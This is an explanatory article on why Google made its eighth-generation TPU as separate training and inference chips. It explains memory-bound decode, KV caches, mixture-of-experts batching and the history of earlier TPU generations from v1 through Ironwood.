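# Why Google split its eighth-generation TPU into a training chip and an inference chip

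## What training and serving ask of a chip

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. In April 2026 Google announced the eighth generation as two separate chips: TPU 8t, mainly for training AI models, and TPU 8i, mainly for serving them, which means running them after training. Ironwood, the seventh generation, was one design for both jobs. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives Google's reason for the split, which is that the needs of the different jobs "have diverged". Those needs differ mostly in memory. Training does a great many calculations for every byte the chip reads from memory, while much of the work of serving does very few.

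### From training to serving

A large language model consists of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The procedure takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all of the procedure is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies input numbers by weights and adds up the products.

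Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Because the text already exists, the chips can work on every position in a passage at once, and an article in *ACM Queue* (2025) attributes part of these models' success to that parallelism. The Chinese lab DeepSeek pre-trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per active weight per token, that comes to about 10²⁵ calculations. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need about 300 years, so developers train on thousands of chips at a time.

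In the next stage, post-training, DeepSeek first trained the model on high-quality examples from particular fields and then used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model answers requests, a stage engineers call inference or serving.

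### One request, from the first token to the last

Suppose a user pastes a letter into DeepSeek-V3, an older model whose dimensions are public, and asks for a summary. The letter and instruction total 1,000 tokens, and the summary will be 100 tokens long. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 671 billion weights in 61 layers.

The model takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. That is more than twice the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of a TPU 8i, so the operator has to spread the model over several chips. HBM is a stack of memory dies right beside the processor. The processor also has its own memory, SRAM, which is far faster but holds only megabytes, so most of the weights have to move from HBM to the part of the chip that multiplies at every step.

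The server starts with prefill, in which it sends all 1,000 tokens through the layers together. Each layer has two parts. In the first, attention, the model calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens to work out how much of each value to blend in. A token's keys and values do not change afterwards, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them for every later token. For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues put the cache at 70 kilobytes per token, which comes to 70 megabytes for the letter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a less compact form of attention, needs 516 kilobytes per token, or about half a gigabyte for the letter.

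The second part of most layers is a mixture of experts (MoE). For each token, a small router picks 8 of 256 sub-networks, called experts, and one additional expert handles every token, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights are used to process a given token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send each token to its experts and then return the results. Engineers use the term "collective" for an exchange in which many chips trade or combine results. This one is an all-to-all, since any chip may need to reach any other. Another common collective, the all-reduce, adds up partial results from all the chips and gives every chip the total.

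After the last layer, the server picks a token from the resulting probabilities and sends it to the user as the first piece of the summary. Then decode begins. The server runs that token through all 61 layers, reading the stored keys and values of everything before it and adding one entry to the cache, to get the second token. The rest of the summary takes 99 such passes, which must run one after another because each takes the latest token as its input.

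So the first 1,000 tokens took one pass together, and the next 99 took one pass each. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) liken prefill to training for this reason. They find existing TPUs inefficient for decode, along with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that Nvidia and others sell for the same work.

### Why memory limits decode

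The standard way to analyze the problem is a roofline estimate, which the Google DeepMind book *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) works through in detail. The time a chip needs for its calculations is their number divided by its peak speed, and the time it needs to fetch the data is the number of bytes divided by its memory bandwidth. The chip can do both at once, so the longer of the two times determines how long the work takes. Which one is longer depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte read.

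Take a 4-bit weight, which occupies half a byte. In a decode step the chip reads it once and then, for each sequence in hand, multiplies it by one number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two calculations per sequence. A server can put many users' sequences through the same step as a batch, and for a batch of B sequences the intensity is

$$\frac{2B\ \text{calculations}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{byte}} = 4B\ \text{calculations per byte}$$

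The 4B calculations per byte can be compared with the chip's peak calculations per second divided by the bytes it can read per second. In a lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Reiner Pope* (2026), Reiner Pope, who worked on TPU architecture at Google and now runs the chip startup MatX, gave the rule of thumb that most GPUs can do about 300 multiplications in the time they take to read one 4-bit weight. Counting additions too, and two weights to the byte, that is 1,200 calculations per byte (TPU 8i works out at about 1,170). 4B reaches 1,200 when B, the number of sequences, is 300. Below that number, memory limits the speed and some of the arithmetic hardware idles, while above it arithmetic is the limit. With a single user, the chip does 4 calculations per byte, which uses a third of one percent of its capacity.

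The threshold depends little on the number format. For an older chip, TPU v5e, Austin and colleagues get 240 with 16-bit weights and 243 with 8-bit weights, because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, which cancels the saving in bytes. The threshold drops to 120 only when the weights are 8-bit but the arithmetic is still 16-bit.

The results are similar on other chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 serving a single user. The chip reads 140 gigabytes of weights to do 140 billion calculations and reaches 0.6 percent of its peak computing speed. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a less extreme case, a batch of 64 on Nvidia's H20. The work requires about 11 calculations per byte read, while the chip can do 74 in the time it takes to read a byte. With the memory running at 80 percent of full speed, the arithmetic units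 reach only 12 percent of theirs, which an engineer might wrongly attribute to a software fault.

It is less clear whether the gap is still widening. Ma and Patterson point out that between 2012 and 2022 the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold, but language models do not use 64-bit arithmetic. Pope thinks the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has stayed reasonably stable over recent generations, though for 16-bit arithmetic it nearly doubled, from 156 on the A100 to about 300 on its successor, the H100.

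Mixture of experts makes it much harder to reach a large enough batch. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, so in a batch of 300 the average expert gets about nine tokens, but the chips still have to read nearly every expert's weights. To give each expert 300 tokens, the batch has to be 32 times larger, or 9,600 sequences. Pope estimated two to three thousand in the lecture, but assumed that DeepSeek uses 32 of its 256 experts, while Zhao and colleagues give 8. Every token also uses the attention weights and the shared expert, which lowers the required batch somewhat. Counting all the weights, each token uses 37 billion of 671 billion, so the batch has to be about 18 times larger, or 5,400 sequences. Austin and colleagues consider even 240 simultaneous requests difficult to achieve outside bulk work.

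All this leaves out the KV cache. The chip research centre imec explains in *What is your GPU* (2026) that the whole batch shares one set of weights but each sequence has its own cache, so the amount of cache to read grows with the batch. Austin and colleagues show that in the simplest form of attention, decode does about one calculation per byte of cache at any batch size. The caches for 9,600 copies of the 1,000-token letter total about 675 gigabytes, as much as all of DeepSeek-V3's weights at one byte each. Past a certain text length, reading a sequence's cache takes longer than doing its arithmetic, so no batch is large enough to reach the compute limit.

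Model designers have therefore shrunk the cache. At a million tokens, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's cache is a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's. A later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), keeps its main cache in 4-bit numbers. It also uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill but 16 billion in decode, which saves arithmetic in prefill, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. Another remedy is speculative decoding, in which a lightweight predictor guesses several tokens ahead. The full model checks them in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token.

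The rule that compute limits prefill and memory limits decode has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in its modelling that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory bandwidth when the input is very short (such as 64 tokens) or very long, and that decode becomes more sensitive to compute at large batches. At a batch of 256, its modelled decode chips were slower than the H100s they were meant to improve on. Sparse models also push prefill towards the memory limit, as *FengHuang* (2025) notes. The letter's 1,000 tokens give each of 256 experts only about 31, far short of the 300 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy, so a server has to prefill several prompts together. Even so, according to *FengHuang*, decode reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation as prefill for Alibaba's Qwen3.

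### Cheap tokens or fast tokens

An operator pays for a chip by the hour whatever the chip is doing, so the cost per token is the cost of one decode step divided by the number of tokens it produces. Each user in a batch gets one token per step. A larger batch therefore produces more tokens per step, but it also makes the step longer, so each user waits longer for the next token. Austin and colleagues calculate this effect for Llama 2 13B, an older model with a large cache, on eight TPU v5e chips with 8,192 tokens of context per request.

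| Requests in the batch | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 201 | 201 |
| 8 | 12 | 82 | 659 |
| 32 | 37 | 27 | 873 |
| 240 | 249 | 4 | 964 |

These are theoretical best cases, and the eight chips do not have enough memory for the last two rows. When the chips serve eight requests at once instead of one, total output more than triples and each user's speed falls by 60 percent. Beyond eight requests, reading the caches takes most of the time, and users lose nearly all their remaining speed for very little extra output. A smaller cache per token improves this tradeoff. A model with 30 billion weights and 100 kilobytes of cache per token, running on sixteen of the same chips, would take an estimated 2.5 milliseconds per step for 4 requests and 21 milliseconds for 256. Each user's speed falls to about an eighth, while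 total output rises nearly eightfold. Even in this case, reading caches takes about 16 of the 21 milliseconds.

Pope estimates that serving without batches can cost a thousand times more per token, and compares a well-run server to a railway. A new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, just as a train leaves on schedule. A request that just misses one batch joins the next, so its token arrives within 40 milliseconds at worst. The interval is roughly the time a chip needs to read all of its HBM once, and a longer one would only give it time to read the same data again.

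Any given hardware also has a minimum time per token, because the chips have to read the active weights once for every token, even with a single user. Users can pay for more speed up to that limit, but it is expensive. Dwarkesh Patel mentions that some coding assistants offer a fast mode at six times the price for 2.5 times the speed.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which each Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens per second at a low-cost setting that gave each user 20 tokens per second. The total includes input tokens, which outnumbered output tokens by about eight to one. Users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, which is fine for a report to be read later but slow for a conversation.

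Fast decode also requires fast links between chips. Zhao and colleagues consider a system in which each chip holds one expert, handles 32 tokens at a time, and communicates over links of 50 gigabytes per second. The all-to-all exchanges alone take 14.8 milliseconds per token across the model's 61 layers, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second however fast the chips calculate. Links of 900 gigabytes per second would raise the limit to about 1,200, a figure they describe as purely theoretical.

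That estimate includes only bandwidth. With messages this small, latency, the fixed delay before a message arrives, often matters more. Ibarra and colleagues report that Google saved about 80 microseconds per layer by merging two small collectives into one. That adds up to 4.6 milliseconds per pass over the 58 MoE layers of DeepSeek-V3, nearly a quarter of Pope's 20-millisecond step.

Prefill and decode suit different batch sizes, so many operators run them on separate groups of chips, which is called disaggregated serving. DeepSeek does this in production, and according to Ibarra and colleagues, Google has done it internally for years.

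### What limits training

During training, no user is waiting for the next token, so the batch can be very large. Austin and colleagues give the example of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, about two million tokens, on 128 chips. Each chip then gets about 16,000 tokens, far above the threshold of 240. Even if an MoE model divided those 16,000 among 256 experts, with 8 experts per token, each expert would get about 500. The main constraint is then the chip's peak arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth.

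The links between chips are the other constraint. When two chips share a matrix multiplication, each can end up with partial sums that it has to send to the other. A larger batch doesn't help, because the sums to send grow in proportion to the calculations, but a larger matrix can. In a two-chip example from Austin and colleagues, compute limits the speed, rather than the link, only when the side of the matrix divided between the chips is more than 8,755 numbers long.

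Chips that process different texts must also combine their corrections to the weights after every batch. DeepSeek-V4's developers rounded the experts' corrections to 16 bits, which halved the traffic needed to combine them. These messages are large, so bandwidth matters more than latency, and Ma and Patterson note that training supercomputers' networks reflect this priority.

Reinforcement learning is part of training, but it includes a step that works like serving. Before the developer can adjust any weights, the model has to generate answers by decode, one token at a time, with a KV cache for each answer. The batches can be large because no customer is waiting, but the chip still has to read the weights and caches from memory at every step, and a long answer takes as many steps as it does in serving. Only the weight update that follows resembles pre-training. Google divided the work between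 its chips accordingly. Gupta and Mugazambi present TPU 8t as the chip for pre-training and TPU 8i as the chip for post-training and serving, although either chip can do both kinds of work.

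## Google's earlier chips, 2015 to 2025

Google had made separate chips for training and serving before TPU 8t and TPU 8i. The first TPU, which Google put into its data centers in 2015, only served models. In 2020 Google deployed its fourth generation in two versions, TPUv4i for serving and TPUv4 for training. Much of the press coverage in April 2026, including Tom's Hardware, nevertheless called the eighth-generation split Google's first, and Quartz (2026) reported that until then "a single chip handled both training and inference across all TPU generations". The mistake probably arose because Google kept the first TPU and TPUv4i for its own use, and every earlier TPU it rented to outside customers could do both jobs.

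### One chip for serving, then two for training

Google started designing TPUs because it could not afford to serve its models. According to *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), a history that Google published, the engineer Jeff Dean and others estimated that if hundreds of millions of people talked to Google for three minutes a day, speech recognition would require about as much computing power as Google then had in total. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google’s Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022) dates the estimate to 2013 and points out that search was free, so the extra computers would have brought in no extra revenue.

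Google began using the first TPU two years later. Andy Swing, an engineer on the project, recalled that the team expected to build fewer than 10,000 but built more than 100,000, for uses including advertising, search, speech and the Go program AlphaGo. Google revealed the chip in 2016, and Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) analyzed its performance in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

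Norm Jouppi, the lead author of that analysis, told Gartenberg that in late 2014, while the first TPU was still being fabricated, the team realized that training was holding back new models. Google therefore built TPU v2, deployed in 2017, as a training supercomputer with 256 chips joined by Google's own high-speed links. TPU v3 followed in 2018 with 1,024 chips.

Quartz's description is right for these two generations, which Google designed for training but also used for serving. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the work done on Google's TPUs at four dates, and its figures for TPU v3 in April 2019 cover training and inference together. Google Cloud customers, who could rent TPUs from early 2018, also used them for both.

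Jouppi kept the chips flexible because his team could not know what models would look like two to eight years later, only that they would still depend on the same kind of mathematics. He thought it better to give up the last 10 to 20 percent of optimization than to build a chip that would be obsolete after a year. On that estimate, Google had fairly little to gain from tuning a chip closely to current models. TPUv4i saved money mainly by being smaller.

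### TPUv4i and TPUv4

In their 2023 paper, Jouppi and colleagues count TPU v4 as Google's fifth chip for machine learning and its third supercomputer. The chip count reaches five only if it includes TPUv4i, which they call TPU v4 Lite, along with v1, v2, v3 and v4. Few people outside Google knew about TPUv4i. Even The Next Platform, which covers data center hardware closely, learned of it only from *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a paper by Jouppi, the computer architect David Patterson and others at Google.

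Jouppi and Swing (2023) called TPUv4 a "superset" of TPUv4i in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, a talk at the chip conference Hot Chips. TPUv4 had two cores of the kind used in TPUv4i and twice the HBM, though it is unclear from their slides whether that means capacity or bandwidth. Each core contains four matrix units, which are grids of 128 by 128 multipliers, and hardware for the other steps of a model.

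| | TPUv4i | TPUv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Serving | Training |
| Cores | 1 | 2 |
| Peak 16-bit calculations per second | About 138 trillion | 275 trillion |
| Large shared memory on the chip | 128 MB | 128 MB |
| Chip area | Under 400 mm² | Under 600 mm² |
| Network | 2D torus | 3D torus |
| Cooling | Air | Liquid |
| Offered to cloud customers | No | Yes |

TPUv4i had half the peak speed of TPUv4 because it had half as many cores, running at the same clock rate. Its peak speed was still higher than that of TPUv3, the training chip from two years earlier, which reached 123 trillion operations per second.

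The Next Platform reported that TPUv4i went into production well before TPUv4, which it guessed had arrived around the end of 2021. Jouppi and colleagues later dated TPUv4's deployment to 2020, the same year as TPUv4i's, so the gap must have been much shorter.

Sharing a core made the second design cheaper to develop. In *TPUv4/4i*, a blogger's annotated extracts from the 2021 paper, the engineers say they derived the layout of TPUv4i's core and shared memory from TPUv4's. The chips also shared a compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the hardware. The engineers had learned that a compiler improves mostly after the chip exists, when developers can time real programs on it, so a new chip reaches full speed sooner if it resembles an old one.

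### What Google wanted from a serving chip

The 2021 paper draws ten lessons from the first three generations, and several explain why Google wanted a smaller chip for serving. Cooling affected the chip's size most directly. Air could cool the 75-watt TPU v1 and the 280-watt TPU v2, but the 450-watt TPU v3 needed liquid (McLellan, 2021, *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*). Liquid cooling is worth its cost only when several neighboring racks share the equipment, as they can in a training supercomputer. Serving chips are better spread around the world, close to users, and InfoQ's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Tensor Processing Units* notes that liquid cooling may not be feasible at every site. According to Byrne, in *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details*, Google gave TPUv4i a single core so that air could cool it.

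Another lesson concerns cost. The engineers argue for judging a chip by its performance per unit of total cost of ownership (TCO), rather than per dollar of purchase price. In the blogger's summary, the formula is

$$\text{TCO} = \text{purchase price} + 3 \times \text{yearly operating cost}$$

where the 3 stands for a working life of three years, and the operating cost includes electricity and the equipment to supply it. Suppose one chip costs $5,000 to buy and $1,000 a year to run, and another that does the same work costs $5,500 and $700. The second is 10 percent more expensive to buy, but over three years it costs $7,600 against $8,000.

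TCO influenced how much memory the engineers put on TPUv4i. SRAM is faster and uses less energy than HBM, but it takes up area, which raises the chip's price, a significant part of TCO. The engineers chose 128 megabytes of shared SRAM because more would have improved performance too little to justify the extra area. That memory still took up 28 percent of the chip's area.

The engineers also found that Google's application developers limited how long a reply could take and did not care about batch size itself. Usually, 99 of every 100 requests had to finish within the limit (the 99th percentile). A faster chip saves money even when users would not notice the speed. For example, if the limit is 10 milliseconds and a chip finishes a batch of 8 in 5 milliseconds, the operator can use a larger batch and lower the cost per request.

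TPUv4i's matrix units summed products in groups of four and then added the 32 group totals in sequence, whereas the usual design would have added all 128 products one after another. This cut the delay through this part of the matrix unit to a quarter. The new adders also took 40 percent less area and 25 percent less power than the usual ones, and the peak power of the matrix units fell by 12 percent. Because these units are the most power-dense part of the chip, the reduction made the chip easier to cool.

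Other lessons were reasons to keep the serving chip similar to the training chip. TPU v1 required developers to convert their models to 8-bit integers, which slightly reduced quality. Early in that project, developers said a 1 percent loss was acceptable, but they had changed their minds by the time the chip arrived. The engineers suggest this was because the models had improved, and one extra percentage point of error matters much more when a model is wrong 12 percent of the time than when it is wrong 40 percent of the time. For TPUv4i, Google kept TPU v3's floating-point formats and added 8-bit integers as an option. Developers could then train a model on the training chip and serve it on TPUv4i without converting it.

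### Why a small chip was enough, and then was not

Jouppi and colleagues recorded the workload on TPUv4i in February 2020, and it included no large language models. Recurrent networks, an older way of processing text and speech, made up 29 percent of it. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, made up 28 percent, recommendation models and similar networks 25 percent, and image-type networks 18 percent.

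None of this needed a large system for every reply. BERT uses the same basic design as today's language models, but it classifies a text or finds something in it rather than writing an answer token by token. Serving BERT is therefore much like prefill, without a long decode stage or a KV cache that grows with the answer.

Recurrent networks are closer to decode. They work through their input one step at a time and use the same weights at each step, so a chip can spend most of its time reading weights. Google gave TPUv4i 128 megabytes of fast memory to address this. It tested the same amount of memory on TPUv4 and found that its applications ran about 1.2 times as fast on average with the memory on as with it off. One recurrent network with few weights and a small batch ran twice as fast.

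The weights of Google's recommendation models also took up little memory. One model that the 2023 paper tracks in detail had 137 million weights in 2022, after growing 4.2-fold in five years, or about a third per year. At one byte each, they would still have nearly fitted in the 128 megabytes. The model also had far larger lookup tables, but each request needs only a few entries from them.

The 2021 paper advised designers to leave room for growth of about 1.5 times a year, or 7.6-fold over five years. That was more than the recommendation model needed, but far too little for language models. McLellan said in 2021 that he had seen figures as high as 40-fold a year for some models. A year later Google had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, nearly 4,000 times as many as the recommendation model.

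PaLM could not fit on any single chip of that generation. TPUv4 had 32 gibibytes of HBM, so holding PaLM would take 16 chips even at one byte per weight, not counting the KV cache. TPUv4i had less HBM and would have needed more chips. On-chip memory no longer helped, since each chip had only 128 megabytes and storing the weights there would take more than 4,000 chips.

Serving a model on many chips also depends on the network between them. Both fourth-generation chips used a torus, a grid in which the last chip in each row links back to the first. The grid was two-dimensional for TPUv4i and three-dimensional for TPUv4. This difference matters most for all-to-all exchanges, whose speed depends on how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other. By the scaling rule in the 2023 paper, making a system 64 times larger raises that capacity 8-fold in two dimensions and 16-fold in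 three.

SemiAnalysis, in *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, cites TPUv4i as a warning about specialization, because Google designed it for inference but could not serve its best models, such as PaLM, on it. TPUv4 proved much better suited to later models. Google began designing it two years before the paper on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set off much of the interest in large language models, and then used 6,144 of the chips to train PaLM. By October 2022, large language models made up 31 percent of the training work on TPUv4. Jouppi and colleagues credit the chip's flexible and balanced design. They add that special hardware for recurrent networks would have been wasted, since these networks had shrunk to 2 percent of the training work.

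I don't think this proves that a separate serving chip was a bad idea. TPUv4i had the same flexible core as TPUv4, but it probably lacked the memory and links to serve PaLM. Google had sized it for models that one chip, or a few, could serve. A chip takes two years or more to design and deploy, and the work TPUv4i was meant for changed in that time.

### From v5e to Ironwood

Google also made two versions of the fifth generation in 2023, v5e and v5p. They differed more in size than in purpose. The v5e was cheaper and had 16 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 96 for the v5p, but Google offered both for training and serving.

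Trillium, the sixth generation, came out in 2024 in only one version. Gartenberg says it has 4.7 times the computing performance per chip of v5e and presents it as a chip to help train Google's next models. A sample report on Google's developer site lists its peak speed as 918 trillion calculations per second, twice v5p's 459 trillion. The largest Trillium system had only 256 chips, connected in a two-dimensional torus, while v5p systems had up to 8,960 chips in three dimensions. Trillium is hard to label as a training or an inference design because the chip was faster than v5p but its largest system was much smaller.

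Google emphasized serving with Ironwood. When it announced the chip in April 2025, Amin Vahdat, who ran its AI infrastructure, told reporters that it was "built from the ground up for inferencing at scale", as Data Center Dynamics reported. Google said it had designed Ironwood for mixture-of-experts models that reason at length before they answer (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Each chip had 192 gigabytes of HBM, six times as much as Trillium, so three chips could hold PaLM's weights at one byte per weight.

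Yet Ironwood was also Google's main training chip. It came in systems of up to 9,216 chips, one and a half times as many as Google had used to train PaLM, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it for "large-scale training, reasoning, and inference". In November 2025, Gupta and Krishnan (2025) described it in *From silicon to softmax* as the hardware behind both training and inference for Google's Gemini models. On the same day, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) wrote in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* that many organizations were shifting their focus from training models to using them. The inference label reflected the market Google expected for Ironwood more than the chip's limits.

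### What was new in 2026

At Hot Chips in August 2026, Google's engineers said the company had roughly alternated between chips optimized for inference and chips optimized for training, and was now making one of each in a single year, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Their account is hard to reconcile with the claim that one chip had always done both jobs.

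Google's earlier TPUs did not strictly alternate between training and inference designs. TPU v2 and v3 were both training designs, and v5e, v5p and Trillium are hard to classify as either. Google also had one chip of each kind well before 2026, since by the end of 2020 it had deployed TPUv4i for inference and TPUv4 for training.

Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) made a narrower claim, that Google had introduced two TPUs simultaneously for the first time. This claim holds up better because Google had announced v5e and v5p months apart, and most people learned of TPUv4i only after it was already in use.

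The serving chip itself changed more. TPUv4i was in effect half of a TPUv4, built for models that needed little more than one chip. TPU 8i is larger than TPU 8t and has eight stacks of HBM to TPU 8t's six. Google designed TPU 8i for large language models spread over many chips, with a network that sends data through fewer chips than the three-dimensional torus, which TPU 8t keeps. Google is also offering both new chips to cloud customers, who never had access to TPUv4i.

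## The decision to build two chips, 2024 to early 2026

Google decided in 2024 to make separate training and serving chips, according to Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure. Few people used AI agents then, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, but when Google announced TPU 8t and TPU 8i two years later, it presented them as chips for "the agentic era". Agents probably strengthened an existing case for separate chips. Models were getting larger and their inputs longer, serving them took many chips working together, and Google was making enough TPUs to cover the cost of a second design. The second design also let Google give work to a second supplier, which may have saved it as much money as the specialization did.

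### What Google's executives said

In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the post that announced the chips on April 22, 2026, Vahdat gave two reasons for the split. Several years earlier, Google had expected customers to need more inference as they put the most advanced models into everyday use. Then, with the rise of agents, it concluded that customers would be better off with separate chips for training and serving. Vahdat added that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google has to predict what customers will need when a chip reaches them.

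Vahdat had given a more exact date the evening before, at a private preview in Las Vegas. "We realized two years ago that one chip a year wouldn't be enough," he said, as Witteveen (2026) reported for VentureBeat in *Google doesn't pay the Nvidia tax. Its new TPUs explain why*. That would be about April 2024. In a similar account from Google's press briefing, reported in ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), Vahdat said Google had been working on both chips for two years, since before many people used or understood agents. The plans grew out of talks with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about where AI was heading and what would hold it back.

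Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, gave an earlier cause that did not involve agents. He called the split "a natural evolution" and told reporters that once generative AI became widespread, Google felt people would want some systems tuned for training and others for inference.

Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, spoke to Bloomberg for *Google Bets on New Chips to Boost AI Results, Challenging Nvidia* (2026), which came out two days before the announcement. Dean said that, with more people wanting quick answers from AI, it "now becomes sensible to specialize chips more for training or more for inference" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Partha Ranganathan, an engineering fellow at Google, recalled that the company had considered separate chips in the early days and decided against them. Ranganathan presumably meant the years before TPUv4i.

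### The part agents played

If Google chose to build two chips before agents were common, the rise of agents cannot have been the original reason. The date is believable, because chips take so long to develop that Google must have started on TPU 8i by about 2024 to offer it in 2026. The reason is harder to check, because all of these statements were made in April 2026 by executives with a commercial interest in the chips.

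Even without agents, Google could see in 2024 that serving was shifting toward longer inputs and longer answers. Its Gemini 1.5, announced that February, was a mixture-of-experts model that could take in a million tokens. In September, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long train of thought before it answers. Agents add to both demands, because each call to the model usually has to wait for the one before it, and the record of earlier steps makes the input longer every time. A chip that Google designed in 2024 for long inputs and long answers would therefore suit agents in 2026, even if nobody had planned for them.

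Google could also adjust the design during development, but it had to fix the amount of SRAM and the number of network ports before manufacturing started. Vahdat wrote that Google sized TPU 8i's SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models in large-scale use, and ITPro says Google increased the number of ports for the chip's new network, Boardfly. Google probably settled both numbers in 2024 or 2025, while the first reasoning models were coming out and before it could measure how customers used agents.

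Google's launch statements are a poor guide to why it designed a chip. In April 2025, a year after Google had decided, by Vahdat's dating, that one chip would not be enough, Vahdat introduced Ironwood as built for inference from the ground up. In 2026 Google Cloud cited another reason for the split, world models, which simulate an environment so that agents can practice in it, and gave Google DeepMind's Genie 3 as an example. Genie 3 came out in August 2025, too late to have prompted the split.

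Vahdat's phrase "one chip a year" also points to a more practical motive. If Google did alternate between training and inference designs, as its engineers said at Hot Chips, then each year either the training group or the inference group had to wait for the next chip or use one designed for the other job. Google could accept that while serving was a small part of the work.

### Why serving needed different hardware

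Ma and Patterson made the fullest technical argument in a paper published in January 2026, three months before the announcement. They wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for serving large language models. Companies had made their inference systems by scaling down training systems, using fewer chips or a smaller chip with less memory or speed. TPUv4i fits that description well. TPU 8i was nearly ready by then, but it is not quite a serving-only chip, because Google also intends it for post-training.

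Ma and Patterson go through the recent changes in language models and mark which part of the hardware each one strains.

| Change | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Delay between chips | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decode | | Yes | Yes | |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Reasoning | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | |
| Long context | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | |
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | |
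| Looking up documents to add to the prompt | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | |
| Diffusion | | | | Yes |

Only diffusion, in which a model produces the whole output at once and refines it over several passes, needs more arithmetic, which Ma and Patterson consider relatively easy to supply. Everything else needs memory or faster communication.

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model can improve it for a modest increase in training cost, but the extra experts take up memory and add to the traffic between chips when the model is served.

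Reasoning makes a model's output much longer. Suppose the model that summarized the 1,000-token letter first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. At 20 milliseconds per token, the user waits nearly seven minutes for the first word of the summary. The KV cache grows from about 77 megabytes to nearly 1.5 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, each with two exchanges between chips, so the reasoning alone requires 2.3 million exchanges, one after another. Making each exchange 10 microseconds faster would save 23 seconds.

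A long input causes trouble mainly because its cache takes up so much memory. At 70 kilobytes per token, one user's million-token input takes 70 gigabytes, a quarter of the HBM on a TPU 8i. The operator then needs more chips to hold the caches, and messages in a larger system pass through more chips. The table therefore lists the delay as an indirect effect.

Existing networks were not suited to any of this because engineers had built them for training. According to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, Vahdat similarly told reporters at the launch that Google's usual way of connecting chips was good at moving large amounts of data but did not support low latency.

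Adding more HBM, the usual kind of memory, is expensive. Its price rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, both per unit of capacity and per unit of bandwidth, while the price of ordinary computer memory fell by about half over roughly the same period. Prices of all kinds of memory jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect that increase to be temporary. Filling a chip with SRAM and leaving out HBM is not enough. The startups Cerebras and Groq both tried this, but language models soon outgrew their chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

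Ma and Patterson recommend four lines of research, and TPU 8i follows one of them, faster communication. They suggest networks with more direct connections, such as the dragonfly, which joins chips into tightly linked groups and then links the groups. Boardfly was inspired by a 2008 paper on the dragonfly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. The two also suggest having the network carry out collectives, for instance by adding up partial results as they pass through a switch. Google put TPU 8i's engine for collectives on the chip instead. Ma and Patterson also propose cutting delay by writing small incoming messages straight to SRAM and placing the arithmetic units close to the network ports.

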